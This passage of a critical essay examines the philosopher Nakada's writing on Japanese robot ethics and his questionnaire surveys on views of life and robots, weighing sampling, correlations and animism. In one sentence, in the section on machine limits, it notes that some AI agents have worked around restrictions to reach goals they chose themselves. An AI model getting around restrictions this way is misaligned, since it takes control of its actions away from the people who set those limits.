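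This is his most useful contribution to roboethics, and engineers outside Japan could use the same table because it does not depend on anything Japanese. That generality weakens the rest of his argument. Nakada finds ba in neural networks, walking robots, haiku and Japanese society, and the more widely it applies, the less it can explain why Japan in particular does not discuss autonomy.

### Does Japan lack a robot ethics?

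In 2012 Nakada described the Japanese discussion as very sluggish because it dealt with neither autonomy nor *ba*. In *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida*, however, Nakada (2019) says that calling Japan's ethical discussion of robots poor is "only a superficial response". Autonomy and responsibility may not be hot topics there, he says, but people commonly accept a variety of views about robots, often based on tradition. He approaches these views through writers on "oneness", including Nishida and Tetsuro Watsuji, and through the Japanese words *kokoro* (a mind that includes sensitivity to things) and *mi* (the body).

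The two statements are compatible if the 2012 one is about academic debate and the 2019 one is about everyday attitudes. But such attitudes don't yet amount to an ethics, because a person may feel grateful to a robot without knowing whether a hospital should buy one.

Nakada suggests shifting the discussion from autonomy to the assumptions that people bring home along with a machine. Sony advertised its robot dog Aibo as "autonomous" and able to act on its own judgement, but did not explain what that meant. Engineers had also given it a fixed set of emotions, which must come from a psychological theory that its owners know nothing about. The makers of the robot seal Paro promised a "healing effect", although there is no agreement on which emotions are basic.

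Nakada also gives the example of Wakamaru, a robot for conversation at home. A small child may believe that Wakamaru is thinking, and a researcher may then take that belief as a reason to say that the robot has a mind. Nakada argues that the child and the researcher are thinking at different levels, and that the researcher has mistaken a fact about the child for a fact about the robot.

In 2021 he asked what a care robot's hands mean to the person they touch, since people have no good words for something half human and half mechanical. *Care Robots and Humanity*, by Asai, Nakada and Kavathatzopoulos, examines the same ambiguity in Japan and Sweden, where ageing populations and staff shortages make such robots attractive.

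The question of responsibility remains. If a self-driving car kills someone in Osaka, a court has to decide who is liable, and the idea of oneness is not much use for that. Nakada's table is slightly more useful because it assigns purposes to people. He warns that debates about a robot's own autonomy can hide the selfish motives of the humans behind it, and gives robot soldiers as the typical case.

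It is unclear how distinctively Japanese these attitudes are. Sakura (2023), in *Theoretical and comparative studies of the concept of "techno-animism"*, studied the habit of treating machines as if they were living things. He found some signs of it in Japanese robotics, but concluded that more research is needed to determine whether it is unique to Japan. Nakada does not think animism fully explains Japanese views of robots, but his argument also needs comparisons with other countries.

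### A "Japanese" AI, and what machines cannot do

In March 2019 Nakada (2019) published an article on whether a "Japanese" artificial intelligence is possible. Judging by its title, the article looks at AI from several viewpoints, including the oneness of subject and object and *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.

His 2012 article suggests what such an AI might look like. He contrasted "classical" AI, which applies explicit rules, with connectionism, in which knowledge is a pattern of activity across a network, and with robots whose behaviour emerges as their bodies interact with their surroundings. He thought both alternatives were close to Nishida's thought, since neither treats knowledge as a set of rules inside a head.

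Nakada was right to favor neural networks, which all the leading AI systems of 2026 use. It is less clear that he was right about the body. He followed the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty in linking imagination to the body schema, and discussed patients with brain damage who could not understand metaphors such as "the leg of a chair". Language models learn mainly from text and have no body of their own, yet they handle such metaphors easily. This suggests that using metaphor competently does not require a body, even if having one adds something to understanding.

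Nakada made few definite claims about what machines cannot do. In 2012 he wrote that a robot cannot judge whether it is autonomous, because it cannot step back and observe the situation it is acting in. As a claim about performance, this is out of date, since the language models of 2026 can describe their own situation and limits, and sometimes remark that a task looks like a test. He could reply that they do this only because people trained them to, but they would still have the ability.

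He also wrote in 2012 that only people can set a robot's purposes, "at least" at the design stage. With that qualification, the claim has held up fairly well, since people still choose what to train a system for. But AI agents now choose many of their own intermediate goals, and some have worked around restrictions to reach them, so it is harder to predict what a machine will do from its designers' purpose.

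Nakada makes a broader claim in 2021. After presenting some survey correlations, he remarks that a computing machine cannot imagine "what is valuable for human life", and so could not have thought of the purpose behind the calculation. A language model of 2026 can propose a study of people's values, write the questionnaire and analyse the answers, so he was wrong if "imagine" means coming up with the idea. But if it means that something matters to the machine as it does to a person with a life to lead, no questionnaire the machine writes could show whether he was right.

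His last known writings on AI return to this boundary. KAKEN lists a 2023 article on the limits and possibilities of robots, AI and machine learning from the viewpoint of the life-world. A shorter conference paper, which he presented in 2022, is about what "knowledge" and "learning" mean where mathematical and engineering conditions meet the real and subjective world. At least some of this thinking therefore probably predates the spread of chatbots from the end of that year. Neither title mentions a particular task that machines cannot do. In the June 2023 report on his last grant, *A comparative study on views on meanings of life*, Nakada still treats Japanese views of robots as part of a wider view of life rooted in seken and fate.

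KAKEN lists only work connected with grants, and his last grant ended with the 2022 fiscal year, so he may have written more since 2023. He does not seem to have made any public statement on AI safety or regulation. The closest are two talks, in 2019 and 2022, to a Japanese information management society's study group on the supervision of AI artefacts (AI人工物の監理). One was about what such artefacts can and cannot do, and the other was about different ideas of truth.

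## What did his surveys find, and how much do they show?

Nakada's account of *seken* and *ba* is partly a claim about what ordinary people think, and he has checked it with questionnaires since the 1990s. He asks people whether they agree with general statements about life, such as that wealth corrupts, and with statements about robots, privacy or self-driving cars. Then he looks for correlations between the two sets of answers. If views of robots correlate with views of life, he takes this as a sign that robots have become part of a shared world of meaning.

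### Grants and samples

The University of Tsukuba lists the main Japanese government grants. From 2007 to 2010 Nakada belonged to a team under Shunji Mikami, which had 18.3 million yen to study how changes in the media affect public opinion. He then led three smaller projects of his own:

- 2010–2012: views of life, society and the internet in East Asia (2.3 million yen)
- 2014–2017: values and information ethics in East Asia (4.2 million yen)
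- 2017–2023: values, information ethics and robot ethics in Southeast Asia (3.6 million yen)

The last project was due to end in March 2020 but ran for three more years. A separate Japanese-Swedish grant funded his work with researchers at Uppsala University.

The table draws on Nakada's 2021 article and his 2020 conference paper, *Rediscovery of an Existential-Cultural-Ethical Horizon to Understand the Meanings of Robots*. His own grants total about ten million yen over thirteen years, enough to pay for only a few national random samples. The first three surveys predate all these grants, and it is unclear who paid for the 2007 one.

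| Year | Place | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Tokyo | 587 adults, random sample |
| 2000 | Tokyo area | 611 adults, random sample |
| 2003 | Germany | 300 students at Tübingen |
| 2007 | Japan | 599 employees in the nuclear power business |
| 2011 | Fukushima, Miyagi and Iwate | 744 internet users aged 25–44, quota sample |
| 2012 (labelled 2010) | Thailand | 141 students at Chulalongkorn University |
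| 2014 | Fukushima, Miyagi and Iwate | 729 people, similar method to 2011 |
| 2014 | Taiwan | 181 students at National Chengchi University |
| 2015 | China | 300 people aged 25–44 |
| 2016 | South Korea | 300 people aged 30–39 |
| 2016 and 2018 | Fukushima, Miyagi and Iwate | 600 people aged 25–44 each time, quota samples |
| 2017 | Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City | 300 people aged 25–44, quota sample |
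| 2017 | Thailand | 300 people aged 25–44 |
| 2018 | Indonesia | 250 people aged 25–44, quota sample |

In a quota sample, researchers recruit a set number of people from each age group and sex so that the mix matches official figures, which in the Japanese surveys were figures for internet users. Such a sample can include the right number of women in their thirties and still consist mostly of people who like answering questionnaires.

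The later surveys of the general public also seem to leave out everyone over 44, who make up more than half of Japan's adults. Most of the recent Japanese data come from the three prefectures that the 2011 earthquake and tsunami hit hardest. Data from these prefectures suit a study of disasters, but they are an odd basis for conclusions about "Japanese minds".

The Tokyo surveys provide a partial check on this. In 1995, 62.7% of Tokyo respondents agreed that frequent natural disasters are a scourge from heaven, and in 2000, 49.5% did. So the idea was already common in Japan before 2011. The 1995 figure may be higher because the Kobe earthquake struck that year. In the three prefectures in 2018, 58.8% agreed with a milder statement, that great disasters can be interpreted as warnings from heaven.

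### Does wealth corrupt?

In 2021 Nakada put most emphasis on the level of agreement with the statement "People will become corrupt if they become too rich". In Japan 80.4% agreed or somewhat agreed (2014), compared with 76.3% in China, 67.3% in South Korea, 85.1% in Taiwan, 85.0% in Thailand and 87.0% in Vietnam. He found the Japanese figure surprising for a people once called "economic animals", and concluded that they regard material wealth as far less important than honesty, mutual respect and unity with nature.

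This goes too far. Somebody can believe that riches corrupt and still want a pay rise. The German students are also a problem for any regional explanation, because 68.7% of them agreed, slightly more than in South Korea. The conference paper has the figures for several other statements:

| Statement | Japan 2018 | Germany 2003 | Vietnam 2017 | Indonesia 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth corrupts | 75.7% | 68.7% | 87.0% | 81.6% |
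| Everyone has a destiny | 75.5% | 35.7% | 82.3% | 85.6% |
| Science cannot explain many things | 82.9% | 60.6% | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Too many people care only about themselves | 77.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 80.8% |
| Doing your best for others is good for you | 68.7% | 91.5% | 94.6% | 86.4% |
| Great disasters can be warnings from heaven | 58.8% | not given | 92.7% | 93.6% |

The gap on destiny is large and probably not due only to comparing German students with Japanese adults. But the Germans agreed more than the Japanese did with the statements about selfishness and kindness.

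Respondents in Indonesia were the most likely to agree that disasters are warnings from heaven. Nakada traces this idea to ancient China, through yin-yang divination, Confucianism and esoteric Buddhism. But most Indonesians are Muslims, and Islam has its own tradition of disasters as divine warnings. People in two countries can therefore give the same answer for different reasons, which the percentages don't show.

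Some of his labels are also stronger than the survey statements they describe. He calls the item about science "denial of natural science", but a physicist could agree that science leaves many things unexplained.

The method is also somewhat circular. Nakada took many of the survey statements from writers on Japanese culture, including Nishida and Kimura, and others from interviews, news reports and psychological scales. He then treats agreement with them as evidence that the tradition survives. This evidence would be stronger if he had also included statements from a rival tradition and respondents had rejected them.

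### A spacecraft and a mother's hands

In the December 2016 survey, Nakada compared seven statements about robots and similar machines with seven about what he calls Japanese "inner minds". One of the "inner minds" statements concerns Hayabusa, a Japanese space probe that returned to Earth in 2010 after years of breakdowns. Respondents said whether they wanted to tell it "thank you, good job", even though they knew it was not a person. Another describes a child silently thanking a mother whose hands are chapped in winter from kitchen work.

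One statement about machines was that self-driving cars seem convenient, but that leaving life-or-death decisions to them without much thought is a problem. Nakada reports a link between this statement and the one about the mother's hands. Because the two are not logically connected, he infers that a common sensitivity links them, and that robots are "entities living together with people" within the same sphere of life.

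A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation that two sets of answers have in common. The conference paper has coefficients for other statements in the same survey:

| View of life | Care robots may isolate people | Life-or-death decisions by cars are a problem | Responsibility for self-driving cars is a problem | Self-driving cars will be safer | Robots should have rights |
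|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth corrupts | .326 | .391 | .439 | .217 | .051 |
| Science cannot explain many things | .348 | .405 | .409 | .216 | .049 |
| Disasters can be warnings from heaven | .267 | .286 | .284 | .021 | .235 |
| Fireworks are beautiful because they are brief | .285 | .273 | .275 | .220 | .195 |

The highest coefficient, .439, means that the two answers share about 19% of their variation, which is quite a lot for single survey questions. The three coefficients of about .05 or less are not statistically significant.

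Nakada found similar links in Vietnam. He used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, to combine several of the views of life into a "criticism of modern civilization" factor. This factor correlated with people's views on both robots and privacy.

The results in Indonesia were mixed. Finding fireworks beautiful because they are brief correlated with all five statements about robots (.205 to .317). But being moved by people who die saving others had almost no correlation with worry about care robots (.026), compared with .344 in Japan.

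### Is it culture, or a habit of agreeing?

With 600 respondents, a coefficient of only about .08 is significant at the usual 5% level. The full version of the table above has 60 coefficients, so chance alone should make about three of them significant. Since 53 are, chance cannot be the main explanation. Something else makes most of these answers correlate, and it may or may not be culture.

One possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Nakada expects a person rooted in *seken* to accept all ten statements about life in the table, so he cannot distinguish people who hold these views from people who tend to agree with any statement. The data contain signs of this tendency. People who think wealth corrupts are more likely to see problems with self-driving cars, but also more likely to think such cars will make society safer. These two opinions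 about the cars are compatible, but if a traditional view of life made people wary of the technology, one would not expect that view to correlate with both.

Habitual agreement cannot fully explain these results either. A person who says yes to everything would say yes to rights for robots, yet that answer is almost uncorrelated with the view that wealth corrupts. The correlations with worries about cars are also about twice as large as the one with safety.

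I suspect that unease about modern life explains the larger correlations better than sensitivity to life does. People who are uneasy about modern life, in the United States as well as Japan, are also uneasy about new machines.

Another problem is that several of the "inner minds" statements combine two questions. The one about the mother's hands ends with the claim that this is what the Japanese mother-child relationship is like, and another describes Japanese people generally as feeling a maker's soul or sincerity in a carefully made object. Agreement may therefore partly reflect how much people like such descriptions of their own nation.

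Nakada could reverse half the statements, for example by asking whether wealth makes people generous, and measure general empathy and pessimism separately. If the links remained, his interpretation would be much stronger.

### The nuclear employees

The 2007 survey covered technical and public relations staff in Japan's nuclear power business, four years before the Fukushima accident. Nakada reports that they had a strong ethical orientation, including critical attitudes towards technology in general. They tended to agree that a nuclear plant "cannot be absolutely safe", since it depends on human beings. But most also agreed that people can feel safe with nuclear power because they can trust technology. He calls this a serious contradiction and treats it as an example of a divided life, in which people do not apply their ethical views in one area to another.

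Agreeing with both statements is less contradictory than Nakada suggests. Many airline passengers know that flying is not absolutely safe but feel safe anyway. One would also expect people who tend to agree with survey statements to agree with both.

His second, more interesting finding was that employees who believed nuclear power was safe and necessary tended to see natural science as reliable and nature as something that benefits people. Those who doubted it tended to think that science cannot determine the meaning of life, and they saw nature as something to protect as well as use. A general habit of agreeing with survey statements would not easily produce these two patterns. But they look like a division of opinion about technology that could exist in many countries, and Nakada had no data on foreign nuclear workers for comparison.

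### Sweden

Nakada made the Swedish comparison with Iordanis Kavathatzopoulos of Uppsala University and Ryoko Asai, who has worked at Uppsala, Meiji and Bochum. Asai and colleagues compare 109 current or former Uppsala students surveyed in 2019 with 400 people from the three Japanese prefectures, surveyed in 2020. Nakada's 2021 article reports 600 respondents for the 2020 survey, from parts of the Tohoku and Kanto regions, so the 400 may be those from Tohoku.

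In Japan, every statement about robots and self-driving cars correlated with every view of life in the comparison, while the statement about smartphones and social media did not. In Sweden, only one item correlated with all these views, the idea that giving robots emotions would help prevent cruelty to them. Asai and colleagues conclude that Japanese people tend to find "life" and "human qualities" in autonomous machines, and that Swedes do so less.

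However, the two questionnaires differed. Items about holding a memorial service for broken robots, giving a robot a name and being moved by the death of Astro Boy, a robot hero of Japanese comics, were grouped with views about robots in Japan but with views of life in Sweden. It is therefore unsurprising that Swedes who wanted robots to have emotions also sympathised with robot funerals. The difference in sample size also matters, because a correlation of .15 would be significant among 400 people but not among 109.

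The simple percentages are harder to reconcile with the idea of a specifically Japanese sensitivity. *Mono no aware* is the feeling that things are touching or beautiful because they do not last, and Nakada measures it with the statement about fireworks and fireflies. In Sweden 60.5% agreed with the statement, compared with 37.2% in Japan in 2016 and 48.5% there in 2018. He also reports that Swedes tended to sympathise with thanking a broken robot or computer.

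Nakada himself warns that his Western data are insufficient, and he increasingly presents the Japanese views as an example of something wider. *Robots and AI Artifacts in Plural Perspective(s) of Japan and the West* (Nakada, Kavathatzopoulos and Asai, 2021) asks whether Japanese ways of seeing have "potentially universal connotations". In the final report on his last grant, Nakada says he found similar views of life in other Asian countries and in Sweden. He may well be right, but then the surveys cannot also explain why Japan differs from the West.

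Koga, Persson and Laaksoharju (2022), one of whom has a post at Meiji's business ethics centre, note the many limitations of international comparisons. They examine how individuals' psychological attitudes relate to their attitudes towards AI instead of simply comparing countries, which avoids treating a few hundred students as representative of a nation.

### Is it animism?

Many writers explain Japanese attitudes to robots by animism, the belief that things have souls. The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* (Japanese people and robots), criticises the modern version, "techno-animism". He divides it into three claims: that Japanese people see souls in artefacts and are friendly towards them in a way that Westerners are not, that this attitude comes from a traditional harmony with nature, and that it suits a future shared with robots.

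He partly accepts the point about souls. In surveys, Japanese students were more likely than British, Irish or American ones to say that objects can have souls. But this belief does not imply friendliness, since a person who hits a faulty television is also treating it as alive. In a 2007 comparison of seven countries, Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots. A 2014 study found Japanese and European students about equally positive.

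Kureha also doubts the supposed harmony with nature, because people in Japan cut down their forests heavily before industrialisation. He worries that praise for a "Japanese" attitude distracts from real problems. His example is the city of Nanto, which gave the robot seal Paro an entry in a family register, though long-term foreign residents cannot have one unless they naturalise.

Kureha does not cite Nakada. He criticizes, among others, the anthropologist Takuji Okuno and Naho Kitano, whose article on the subject appeared in the ICIE's journal. Nakada had already answered the charge of animism. He concedes that someone might call the link between Hayabusa and robots animism, but says animism could hardly explain the link between a mother's hands and a self-driving car.

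That reply is fair, but ruling out animism does not establish *seken*, because empathy or a habit of agreeing could also produce the link. Kureha's second criticism applies to Nakada more directly. Nakada attributes people's answers to Buddhism, Confucianism and Shinto, but the correlations he reports include no measure of religious belief or practice.

### Newer comparisons of Japan and the United States

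Ikari, Sato and colleagues did measure religion in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023). They asked 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot, for example by firing a pellet gun at it. Japanese respondents disapproved more, by about half a standard deviation. But the two countries did not differ significantly in animistic habits. The scale for these habits included a statement very similar to Nakada's, that handmade objects acquire part of their maker's soul.

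The two countries differed in how these views were connected to caring about robots. In Japan, people with more animistic and anthropomorphic views cared somewhat more about robots (a standardised coefficient of .19), while in the United States they cared very slightly less (−.06). These figures allow for age, education, empathy and experience with robots. The result supports Nakada's general approach better than most of his own data do, because he too argues that culture lies in how views are linked. The effect is modest, though, and religious belief itself explained less than these views did.

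Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, studied behaviour, which avoids the problem of people agreeing with statements. They had 600 people in Japan play one of two games for small sums of money, against either a person or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. In one game, the first player could stop at once, with 30 points each, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could share the gains, with 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

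American players cooperated less with the AI than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not the AI. Japanese players cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. Karpus and colleagues had expected Japanese players to exploit the AI too, though perhaps less than Americans did.

So people in Japan and the United States probably treat machines differently. But Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean only country of residence, and neither study tested whether *seken* contributes to this difference.
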